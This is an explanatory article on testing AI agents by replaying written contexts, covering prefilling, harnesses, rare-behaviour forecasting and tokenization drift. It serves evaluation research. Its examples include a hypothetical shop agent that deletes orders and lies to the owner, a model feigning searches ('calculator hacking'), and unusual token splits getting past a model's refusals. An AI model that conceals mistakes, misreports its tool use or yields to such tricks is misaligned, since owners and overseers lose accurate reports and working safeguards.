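# The context window as a frozen language model's entire state, and where that assumption breaks

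## Tokens, weights, context and the software around a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do agents, which are programs that let a model work through a long task by calling tools, for instance to read files, run commands or send email. Companies and government institutes test these models, mostly in artificial situations, and hope that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in real use. One argument for this is that a model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so its next output depends only on the text it receives. If a test supplies the same text as real use, the model should behave the same way, even if the events in the text never took place. How far this holds depends on details of the model and of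 the software that feeds it text.

### What a model computes

A model reads and writes tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own number. Microsoft estimates in a guide for developers of AI agents that one token is about three quarters of an English word, so 150,000 tokens are about 112,000 words, the length of a fairly long novel. The weights are the billions of numbers that the network learns in training and that determine how it turns input into output. A model is frozen if its weights do not change while it is in use.

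Write $\theta$ for the weights and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the tokens so far. One pass through the network gives

$$p_\theta(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n),$$

a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Software then draws one token from this distribution (the step called sampling), appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. The loop ends when the model produces a stop token or the reply hits a length limit. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the probabilities of all possible replies to a given context make up the model's behaviour distribution in that context. Testers mostly care about this distribution. A single reply is one draw from it, and a harmful reply with a probability of one in a thousand will usually not show up in one draw.

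Temperature is a setting that reshapes the distribution before the draw. As Real Python explains, the software divides the network's raw scores by the temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities, so that a token with score $z_i$ gets

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Three candidate tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of $T = 1$, and 87%, 12% and under 2% at $T = 0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token should always win, making the model fully predictable. In practice, identical inputs can give different outputs even at zero, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Microsoft attributes this to floating-point arithmetic, the batching of requests and differences in infrastructure. Some providers have withdrawn the setting altogether. Anthropic's models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature other than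 1.0, according to Real Python.

Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat is still only a sequence of tokens. A chat template is the rule that turns a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant), into that sequence, usually by adding control tokens that mark where a message begins and whose it is. These tokens can differ even between models built from the same base model, as they do for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, and either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong set. If the token that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

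The software developer Ronacher (2025) notes in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem* that, for the core model, user text and assistant text differ only in these markers and the formatting around them. A marker that labels a passage as the assistant's therefore doesn't prove that the model wrote it.

The context is the sequence of tokens that the model receives in one call. The context window is the maximum length, and it must also hold the model's output. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists what counts toward the limit: the system prompt (standing instructions at the start), every message, tool results, images, tool definitions, and the new reply with any reasoning before it. Anthropic's current models have windows of a million tokens, and some older ones have windows of 200,000.

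### The model and the system around it

On its own, a model only produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email, and it stops after one reply. The harness is the software that assembles each context, runs the tools and stores the results. The word has no settled meaning. Anthropic writes in the documentation for its coding agent that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* notes that this broad use covers everything that isn't the model, and that some people reserve "scaffold" for the part that shapes behaviour, such as the system prompt and the tool descriptions.

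De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, tries to pin the term down with four conditions, all of which must hold while the task is running:

- a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation
- an interface through which the model can perceive and change something outside itself
- active management of what enters and leaves the context
- at least one control (a limit, a check, a piece of ordinary code) that works whether or not the model obeys instructions

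This excludes the evaluation harness, an older use of the word for software that runs a system on a set of tasks and grades the results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) goes further and treats everything as part of the third condition. It argues that tools, memory and sandboxes are ultimately ways of giving the model the right context at each step, because everything a model does depends on its context window.

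Separating the model from the system matters because people tend to credit the model with what the system does. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran one model, GPT-5.4 mini, with the same weights under several harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of long command-line tasks, it solved 36.0% under a harness written in code and 57.3% when the researchers gave OpenAI's Codex agent a plain-language version of the same policy as ordinary instructions. The code harness had been automatically optimised with a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, which may explain part of the gap.

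### An online shop, and one call in detail

A hypothetical coding agent has maintained a small online shop for 30 days, fixing bugs, changing prices when the owner asks, and answering customers and suppliers. After 299 steps, each a model call and the tool result that followed, its context holds 150,000 tokens. Outside the context, it has a notes store for facts worth remembering (such as which supplier delivers late), a code repository containing the shop's website, and a mailbox for communicating with people. This set-up is ordinary. Claude Code, for example, lets Claude write notes for itself and loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index at the start of each session.

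On day 30 the owner writes that discount codes fail at checkout. The next steps follow the pattern that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

1. The harness assembles a request. It contains general instructions, the definitions of the tools, a message about which folders the agent may write to, the project's own instructions, the current working directory, all the earlier messages and tool results, and last the owner's complaint.
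2. The provider's server turns the request into one sequence of tokens. In OpenAI's case the server sets the order of the opening items and adds a system message of its own, so the context can contain text that the shop's owner never sees.
3. The model generates tokens, one at a time. The output here is a stretch of reasoning followed by a tool call: a short structured text that names the shell tool and a command to print the checkout code.
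4. The harness reads the tool call, checks that the agent has permission, and runs the command. The model has executed nothing. It has only written a request in a format that it learned in training.
5. The harness appends the reasoning, the tool call and the printed code to the list and sends everything again. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one.

That completes one step. The next call might produce an edit to the file, the one after that a test, and the loop continues until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call. A run is a series of steps in which each step shapes the next context. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a similar loop that checks at the end of each round whether the context has grown past a threshold. Past that point, a harness usually compacts the context by replacing the history with a shorter version, often a summary, and continues from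 there.

### State

The state of a system is the information about its past that is needed to fix the probabilities of what it does next. If $H$ is the complete history and $S(H)$ some summary of it, the summary is a state when

$$P(\text{next} \mid H) = P(\text{next} \mid S(H)).$$

A photograph of a chessboard is an incomplete summary of the game because it doesn't show whose turn it is, or whether a king has already moved and so lost the right to castle. Two games with identical boards can therefore allow different moves. If the summary includes those facts and a few similar ones, the rest of the game's history doesn't affect which moves are legal next.

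Programmers call a service stateless when it keeps nothing from one request that could change its answer to the next. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Microsoft's guide says the model has no access to a previous conversation unless that conversation is put back into the context. The term is a little awkward given the definition above, because a stateless call does have a state, which is the context that arrives with the request. The model keeps no copy of it afterwards.

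This is why Codex sends the whole history again at every step, and the repetition shows in the token counts. In the code-harness condition on Terminal-Bench, Pan and colleagues recorded an average of 223 model calls per run, with 10.4 million tokens read and 17,500 written, or roughly 600 tokens read for each one written. OpenAI will also store a conversation on its own servers, so that a developer sends only the new message and an identifier, but the earlier tokens still go into the context and OpenAI still bills for them as input. Providers save computation by keeping intermediate results for text the model has already processed (the key/value cache), which Ronacher treats as a working state derived from the tokens.

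The context is not the entire state of the shop agent as a whole. A note that the harness has not yet loaded, a file that another programmer changed this morning and an email on its way from a supplier can all affect what the agent does tomorrow, even if none of them appear in today's 150,000 tokens. The replay claim, that the same weights, tokens and sampling settings give the same behaviour distribution however the tokens were produced, is about the model at a single call.

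### Prefilling

If a call depends on its context, a tester can write that context instead of waiting for it to arise. Prefilling means inserting text into the model's earlier turns, or at the start of its reply, that the model did not write there. It has harmless everyday uses. In an example from Hugging Face, a developer who wants an answer in JSON, a structured data format, starts the assistant's message with the first few characters of a JSON record and leaves the message open, so the model has to continue it.

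*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models notice such insertions and distinguishes three forms. A tester can supply part of the model's private reasoning and break off mid-sentence, supply the opening of the visible answer (about 25 words in the paper's experiments), or invent a complete earlier assistant turn and follow it with a new user message. The third form matters most for the shop agent. To see what the model does at step 300, the tester writes the first 299 steps, including tool calls, tool results and emails, and calls the model once.

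Providers have begun to restrict what developers can write on a model's behalf. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request with a partly written reply returns an error. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* requires developers to return blocks of the model's reasoning with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced them. This rule is meant to deter people from copying a model's abilities by extracting its reasoning. An invented history for these models therefore cannot include genuine reasoning blocks.

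The main reason to write the 299 steps instead of running them is that the tester can then repeat step 300 many times from the same history. Writing them also avoids a 30-day wait, but so would running them back to back in a simulated shop. Suppose the tester is checking whether the agent would hide a mistake from the owner at step 300, and it would do so one time in a hundred. Seeing this once takes about a hundred tries. With a written history, that means a hundred model calls on one fixed context. Live runs would need 30,000 calls, and they would not reach the same step 300, because sampling makes each run different.

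Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of new input and $0.20 per million tokens of input that the provider has cached. If the context grows evenly to 150,000 tokens, one full run costs a little under $6 in input charges and a hundred cost nearly $570, while a hundred calls on the written context cost about $4. The tester can also change one detail, such as the tone of the owner's last email, and keep the other 149,900 tokens the same.

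Prefilling also lets testers examine situations that a model would seldom reach by itself. Wang and colleagues describe misalignment-continuation evaluations, in which the history shows the model partway through a seriously harmful course of action and the test is whether it continues. A well-behaved model could take a very large number of runs to begin such a course unprompted. In the shop, the tester might write a history in which the agent deleted a week of orders on day 12 and told the owner that the supplier's system had failed. The owner's next email, on day 30, asks for the truth about the missing orders.

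## The argument that the context is the model's whole state

In that test the agent never deleted any orders. The tester wrote all 150,000 tokens, including the deletion and the lie. Suppose that an agent running the same model in a real shop deleted a week of orders on day 12 and lied about it, and that its context on day 30 contains exactly the same tokens. According to the replay claim, the model is as likely to confess to the tester as to the real shop's owner.

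### Four premises

The claim follows from four premises:

1. Both calls use the same weights, and neither call changes them.
2. The network computes the next-token probabilities from the weights and the tokens, and from nothing else.
3. Both calls receive the same tokens in the same order.
4. The software draws tokens from those probabilities by the same rule in both calls.

Write $c$ for the context and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ for a possible reply. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole reply into one factor per token:

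$$P_\theta(y \mid c) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_\theta(y_j \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

In principle a model could have separate weights for each position in the text, but learning that many would take far too much data, so the same $\theta$ appears in every factor (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, *Large Language Models*, 2026). The right-hand side therefore contains a single set of weights and some strings of tokens.

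Let $c$ be the deployment context and $c'$ the test context, with $c = c'$. The first factor is then the same in both calls. Appending any first token $y_1$ to both contexts leaves them identical, so the second factor is also the same, and this repeats until the stop token. Every possible reply therefore has the same probability in both calls, so the two behaviour distributions are identical.

The algebra is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on its premises. The premise that the weights are frozen is usually easy to satisfy, because the tester only has to call the right release, but it fails for systems that learn in use. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these systems, including Titans, whose memory module keeps training while the system runs.

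The premise that the network reads only weights and tokens describes how most current language models work. A provider's cache can look like an exception, but computing its contents again from the weights and the tokens would give the same numbers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, relies on this in training. When many training samples begin with the same text, MiniMax's software processes that text once for all of them, which makes training up to 40 times faster, and the report treats the shortcut as mathematically equivalent to processing each sample alone. (On real hardware, rounding and the batching of requests still cause small deviations, which the next section covers.)

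The premise about tokens covers the full context, which can contain more than the transcript a tester sees. When MiniMax's researchers removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context but kept the visible messages and tool results, scores on agent benchmarks fell, most of all on long search and software tasks. Two contexts with the same transcript can therefore produce different behaviour without contradicting the replay claim.

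The argument applies to the network and the sampling rule together. Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, include the sampling rule by defining $p_\theta$ as the distribution after the software has applied the temperature and any truncation (discarding unlikely tokens before the draw). Two calls at different temperatures therefore have different $p_\theta$, even with the same weights and tokens.

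### A language model as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) shows that any model which turns a string of tokens into next-token probabilities is equivalent to such a chain. The states are all the strings of up to $K$ tokens, where $K$ is the length of the context window. At each step the chain adds one token to the string, with the probability that the model gives to that token, and drops the oldest token if the string already has $K$ tokens.

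Take a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, and a window of two tokens. There are six possible strings, and a made-up model might behave like this:

| Current state | Next token a | Next token b | Next state after a | Next state after b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 0.7 | aa | ab |
| b | 0.6 | 0.4 | ba | bb |
| aa | 0.1 | 0.9 | aa | ab |
| ab | 0.5 | 0.5 | ba | bb |
| ba | 0.2 | 0.8 | aa | ab |
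| bb | 0.9 | 0.1 | ba | bb |

Suppose the model starts from a, writes b, and then writes a. The text aba is too long for the context window, so the first a drops out and the state is ba. The probability of this path is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. From ba, the model writes b with probability 0.8 and writes b twice in a row with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

If a tester types ba directly, the chain is in the same state, so the probabilities of what comes next are still 0.8 and 0.4. The 0.35 is how often the model would reach ba by itself, and it has no effect on what the model does after ba.

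The next token depends on earlier tokens in the window as well as the last one, though the word "Markov" sometimes suggests that only the last one counts. Three of the six strings end in a, but b follows them with probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8. Pethkar and colleagues use a chain over single tokens for part of their theory, but they call it an approximation and note that a language model is more precisely a chain of order $K$, with the whole window as its state.

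In this six-state example, only 12 of the 36 possible moves between states have a probability above zero, because each string can lead to only two others. Zekri and colleagues trained a small network on a sequence of 40 zeros and ones, with a window of three tokens, which gives 14 states. They then worked out its complete transition table by entering every possible string and recording the probabilities, without waiting for the network to generate each string itself.

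This is impossible for a real model. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 has about $10^{9632}$ possible moves, compared with $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens of training text. A context as long as the shop agent's will practically never occur twice unless someone copies it, so nobody can check the replay claim by collecting natural repeats of a long context and comparing what the model did each time.

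The equivalence between context and state is true by construction, because it starts from a function whose only input is a string of tokens. Whether a particular commercial service is such a function is a separate question. Commercial systems rarely drop one token at a time and usually compact the history instead. This changes how the next context is produced, but the model's state is still that whole context, including the summary.

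### Nothing marks where the tokens came from

If the context is the model's whole state, the model has no information about where the text came from beyond what the tokens reveal. Model providers treat this as normal. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that earlier turns don't need to have come from Claude and that they can write synthetic assistant messages. MiniMax applies the same idea in training, defining the state as the current content of the context window. It uses each pair of context and reply as a separate training sample, whether the context was produced by appending a message, cutting old text or rewriting the whole history.

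A frozen model that deleted the orders on day 12 kept nothing from that call except the tokens that went into the context, and those tokens are in the test too. The argument can still feel wrong here because a person who destroyed records remembers doing it, and so would probably answer the owner differently from someone who was framed, even with the same paperwork.

The tokens can still reveal that a history is invented, because a tester may get the agent's usual phrasing wrong or describe an action that this model would hardly ever take. This is compatible with the replay claim, which implies that a real history with the same odd passages would raise the same suspicion. A later section covers how well models recognise invented histories.

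The claim also gives no information about how often a context arises. Let $b(c)$ be the probability of some behaviour in context $c$, and $D(c)$ the share of real contexts that are exactly $c$. The rate of the behaviour in deployment is

$$r = \sum_c D(c)\, b(c).$$

Replaying $c$ many times gives an estimate of $b(c)$. If a tester makes up a context in which the model has already deleted the orders, replaying it shows how the model handles the owner's question afterwards, but not how often the model deletes orders.

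One way to get a realistic $D$ is to take contexts from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations from an earlier deployment, kept everything up to a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the replies and compared those rates with the rates after release.

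Their study also comes close to testing the replay claim directly. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the result with what it had actually done there. The rates should have matched except for sampling noise, but in several categories they differed, and this mismatch explained most of the largest forecasting errors. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the real rate was 35.2. Without the mismatch, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

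Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one in production, which they have since fixed. If so, the error was in the premises about tokens and sampling, not in the algebra. The result is still sobering, because few testers will have better access to a model's production setup than the company that runs it.

### Rare behaviour and the number of replays

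Even a perfect replay of a context gives only one sample from the model's distribution of behaviours. If a behaviour has probability $p$ in that context, the chance that $n$ independent replays all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, a tester who runs 1,000 perfect replays will miss the behaviour about 90% of the time, since $0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the tester needs about $3/p$ replays, here 30,000. On the shop agent's 150,000-token context, at the prices in the previous section, that costs about $900 in input charges. The same number of full 30-day runs would cost about $170,000. A tester who sees no cases in 1,000 replays can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%, which is still 30 times higher than 1 in 10,000.

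Deployment involves many more draws than testing does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. If a deployment involves $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one case is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

With every $p_i$ at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one occurrence is 63% over 10,000 queries and more than 99.99% over 100,000. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to expect such behaviours to exist. Many freshly trained models produce undesirable output frequently, and only later training and guardrails make it improbable.

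A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can use the chain rule to compute the probability of a specific reply, however small, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This takes a single pass through the network. Jones and colleagues used this method for much of their work. But a behaviour usually has a huge number of possible wordings, so the probability of one particular lie about the supplier can be tiny even if the agent lies half the time.

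Their main method extrapolates across queries. They measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each of up to 1,000 queries and convert it into the score $-\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly with the score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the score of the worst query in a much larger deployment.

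In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. That is useful, but a tenfold error is large when the decision is whether to release a model. The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

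*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. One method it evaluates splits a rare event into a series of more common ones, each conditional on the one before. An event with a probability of one in a million could become six stages with a probability of one in ten each, and every stage needs only a modest number of samples. The paper's tests include a single-layer network, so it's unclear how well the method carries over to an agent with 150,000 tokens of history.

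Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same limit. A simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million, since by the formula above the chance of seeing it is a little under 10%.

### When test contexts differ from real ones

Testers seldom have the exact contexts that a model will meet in deployment, so it's useful to know how much a difference can matter. The standard measure is total variation distance, which Zekri and colleagues define as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

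$$d_{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

*When to Trust Your Model* (a paper of 2019 about robots that learn in simulation) proves a lemma that fits here. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) considers two distributions over pairs of items. The distance between them is at most the distance between the distributions of the first item, plus the largest distance between the distributions of the second item given the first. Let the first item be the context and the second the reply:

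$$d_{TV}(\text{contexts and replies}) \le d_{TV}(\text{contexts}) + \max_c\, d_{TV}(\text{replies given } c).$$

The replay claim makes the last term zero, because the same context gives the same distribution of replies in the test and in deployment. So if the contexts differ by $\varepsilon$, the rate of any behaviour differs by at most $\varepsilon$.

This guarantee is good for common behaviours. If the agent hides a mistake in 30% of test contexts and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the real rate is between 28% and 32%. But the guarantee is nearly useless for rare behaviours. If the test rate is 1 in 10,000, the same $\varepsilon$ allows a real rate anywhere from zero to 2.01%, about 200 times the test rate.

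Ordinary gaps between test and real contexts can cause this. Suppose that the shop's owner threatens to call a lawyer in 2% of real contexts but in no test context. If the agent hides its mistake in half of those cases, the real rate is about 1%, a hundred times the test rate of 1 in 10,000. To guarantee that the real rate is at most double the test rate, the tester would need $\varepsilon$ to be no more than 0.0001.

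The bound compares whole collections of contexts, so it doesn't help with a single context that is almost right. Two strings that differ in one token are two different states. In the table above, ab and bb differ by one letter, but the probability of a is 0.5 after one and 0.9 after the other. Baptista and colleagues point out that strings of tokens have no built-in notion of closeness, which is why a network first maps tokens to points in a continuous space, where it can interpolate between texts. As a result, similar contexts often lead to similar behaviour. This tendency comes from training, and testers have to measure how far it holds for a particular change.

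### From one reply to a whole run

The replay claim covers one reply. In a run, each reply has consequences, and the consequences shape the next context. Let $a_t$ be the model's reply at step $t$, $o_t$ the result that comes back, and $w_t$ the hidden state of the environment, meaning everything outside the context that can affect future results. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) gives the contents of databases and the preferences of users as examples. The probability of a run of $N$ steps that starts from context $c_1$ is

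$$P(w_0) \prod_{t=1}^{N} \underbrace{p_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)}_{\text{model}}\; \underbrace{T(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, a_t)\; O(o_t \mid w_t, a_t)}_{\text{environment}}, \qquad c_{t+1} = g(c_t, a_t, o_t).$$

At each step the model produces a reply, the reply changes the environment according to $T$, and the environment returns a result according to $O$. The harness, $g$, then builds the next context. *PABU* (2026), a paper on making agents more efficient, describes the environment's part in much the same way.

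The replay claim applies only to the factor $p_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)$. On day 30 the shop agent's first move is to print the checkout code. If the tester has the right context, the model will issue that command with the same probability as in the real run. But the output depends on the file, and if another programmer edited the real file that morning, the test and the real run will have different contexts from the next step on.

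The four things that break the link between context and behaviour enter the formula in different places:

| What lies outside the context | Where it enters | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | $g$, which then also draws on stored records when it builds $c_{t+1}$ | The harness loads the note about a late supplier, or doesn't |
| Tool-side state | $w_t$, through $T$ and $O$ | The checkout code that another programmer edited |
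| Side effects | $w_t$, in the part that contains people and outside systems | A supplier cancels a delivery after the agent's email |
| Continual learning | $\theta$, which becomes $\theta_t$ and changes over time | The provider updates the weights overnight on the shop's conversations |

Continual learning is the only one of the four that changes the model's factor. With the other three, the replay claim remains true at each step, and the tester's difficulty is supplying the right context for the next step. A tester can in principle copy a file or a database but not a supplier, so tool-side state and side effects need separate treatment even though they share a symbol.

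*Recursive Semantic Divergence* also treats the history as the state of the whole run, by replacing the hidden state with the probabilities of its possible values given the history. The replacement is standard and mathematically sound, but it helps a tester only if the test environment draws the hidden details with those same probabilities. For example, the history may not mention whether the deleted orders have a backup. Only some real shops with this history would have one, and an agent that finds a backup might quietly restore the orders instead of confessing. The tester has to choose whether to include a backup, usually without knowing how common backups are in such shops.

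A behaviour's rate per run also differs from its rate per reply. A behaviour with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring at each step occurs in about 3% of 300-step runs. A tester who replays only step 300 could easily conclude that it almost never happens.

Small errors in the environment add up in a similar way. Suppose that at each step, whatever the history so far, the test environment's results differ from the real ones by a total variation distance of at most $\delta$. By the lemma above, each step increases the distance between the two runs by at most $\delta$, since the model's factor adds nothing, so the distance after $N$ steps is at most $N\delta$. With $\delta = 0.001$, roughly a tool that returns something wrong one time in a thousand, the bound for a 300-step run is 0.3, so any behaviour could be up to 30 percentage points more or less common in the test than in reality. (A slightly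 sharper calculation, $1 - 0.999^{300}$, gives 0.26.) At 1,000 steps the simple bound reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out, and MiniMax describes training runs with thousands of actions.

The bound is a worst case, and it counts a slightly different timestamp the same as a missing backup. If most wrong results are harmless, like the timestamp, the real difference is much smaller than the bound.

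*When to Trust Your Model* shows how errors accumulate in a network trained to predict the movements of a simulated hopping robot. When the researchers ran a 450-step sequence through the network 1,000 times, the predictions spread out until the regular hopping motion was barely recognisable. Predictions 500 steps long were too inaccurate for the robot to learn from. The paper instead starts each prediction from a state the robot has actually reached and predicts only a few steps ahead. Predictions of a single step kept much of the benefit.

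A tester can use the same approach by starting from a recorded context and simulating only the next few steps. With five simulated steps and the same $\delta$, the bound is 0.005 instead of 0.3, but the test covers only what happens after the recorded point. Williams and colleagues simulated just one reply per conversation, and in preliminary experiments they found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Those were mostly ordinary ChatGPT conversations, however, and a coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls depends much more on what the tools return.

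## What it takes to reproduce a context exactly

Most people who want to start a test from a recorded context have only a transcript of the messages, tool calls and results shown in a chat window or log file. The replay claim is about tokens, weights and a sampling rule, not displayed text. A replay can differ from the original call because the transcript omits text, the same text turns into different tokens, something other than the tokens changed the numbers inside the network, or a different machine or program did the arithmetic.

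Suppose the shop agent hides its mistake with probability $b$ in the real context and $b'$ in the replayed one. If the tester runs the replay $n$ times and counts, the estimate $\hat b$ misses the true value by

$$\hat b - b = (b' - b) + e,$$

where the sampling error $e$ has a typical size of $\sqrt{b'(1-b')/n}$. With $b'$ at 10%, that is about one percentage point after 1,000 replays and 0.3 after 10,000. The first term stays the same however many replays the tester runs. A difference that nudges each call in a random direction is therefore mostly harmless noise. A difference that pushes every replay the same way is a systematic shift, and more replays only make the tester more confident in the wrong number.

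### Text outside the transcript

The provider's server builds the token sequence from the developer's list of messages. According to Ronacher, the server can add content that isn't in that list: role markers, tool definitions in a proprietary format, and sometimes the output of tools that run on the provider's servers. Providers often withhold a model's reasoning too, and give the developer encrypted data to send back to continue the conversation.

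A log of the shop agent's first 299 steps would therefore contain every command and email, but not the provider's own system message, and probably not the reasoning behind each step. A developer who saved the encrypted blocks can send the original history back unchanged, and the server can restore their contents. But a tester can't alter the reasoning in the blocks, because the tester can't read them. The tester depends on the provider even more if the whole conversation is stored on the provider's servers. Ronacher could not find out how long OpenAI's stored conversations stay usable, and some of his got stuck in ways he couldn't recover from.

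A log can also contain more than the model saw. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for coding agents that cuts the middle out of long command outputs, and warns that this can hide the test failure the model needs to see. If the shop's log keeps the full output and the tester replays that, the replayed model reads lines that the real one didn't. It might then fix a bug that the real agent missed, and the tester would not know why.

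Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of user complaints to three product changes, two of which altered the context. One of these, in the spring of 2026, added a line to Claude Code's hidden system prompt telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that the added line caused a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

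In the other change, Anthropic meant to save money by clearing old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less of the record of why it had chosen its course. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool calls. A transcript of only messages and tool calls would not show that the reasoning was missing. The bug took over a week to find, partly because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, including those Anthropic's staff used to test the public version.

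Hidden text produces a systematic shift, since the same line is present in every real call and absent from every replay. A 3% drop on one evaluation is small, and most hidden lines probably do less than that. But the effect depends on what the tester is measuring. An instruction to keep final responses under 100 words could plausibly lead the shop agent to leave the deleted orders out of its report to the owner, and a tester who didn't know about the instruction would get the rate of concealment wrong by a lot. (Small features of hidden text, such as formatting tags, can also show a model that a history is invented, which the next section covers.)

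Ronacher points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can feed it token sequences directly, which removes this gap. With a closed model, only the provider can rebuild the full context.

### The same text in different tokens

Having all the text may not be enough to reproduce a context exactly, because a tokeniser's vocabulary usually allows several ways to write the same string. In the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, "The" is one token, but "T" and "he" are tokens too. The tokeniser always splits a given string the same way, called the canonical split, but the model can sample "T" and then "he".

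In *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post on the blog of vLLM (a widely used program for running models), the team behind Microsoft's training framework Agent Lightning gives the word "HAVING" as an example. The shop agent might well write it, since it is a keyword in database queries, for instance in a search for customers with more than one order. The log stores the query as text, and the tester encodes that text again:

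| Text in the log | Tokens the model wrote | Tokens after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|
| HAVING | H, AVING | HAV, ING |
| The | T, he | The |

In the first row, two tokens have changed and the context has the same length. In the second row, the context is one token shorter, and everything after the change moves up one position. The log looks perfect in both cases, but the two contexts are different strings of tokens. They are therefore different states in the Markov chain of the previous section, and the replay claim does not apply to them.

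*How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) measured how often a reply's tokens change when it is decoded to text and encoded again. The test used replies to arithmetic and school maths questions from four open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. The smallest model had the highest share of changed replies, 5.2% of 2,048, on word problems in chat format. For the three larger models the share was never above 0.4%. Changed tokens made up at most 0.08% of all sampled tokens. Of the 274 altered stretches, re-encoding merged separate tokens in 201, moved a token boundary in 65, as in HAVING, and split a token in 8.

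If the shop agent wrote 30,000 of its 150,000 tokens itself, 0.08% of them is 24 tokens. That is a rough figure, because small models' short maths answers may not resemble a large model's code and emails. The other 120,000 tokens are mostly tool results and messages. The tokeniser produced these, so encoding the text again gives the same tokens if the software splits it at the same points. Splitting it at different points changes little. When Dong and Qin encoded the model's text and a tool's text together instead of separately, the tokens differed at 19 of 8,564 boundaries, each time because an equals sign had merged with the dot or minus sign after it.

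The evidence on whether 24 odd tokens affect behaviour is fairly reassuring. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gave models text in unusual splits and found instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) from many families extremely robust to them. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compared output on the canonical split, random splits and a split into single characters, and found that robustness varies by language. An English-language shop is therefore probably safer than one that operates in a language the model handles less well. Safety testers have more reason to worry, because Geh and colleagues (cited by Dong and Qin) found that an unusual split of an unsafe request can draw a response from a model that refuses the same request in its usual tokens.

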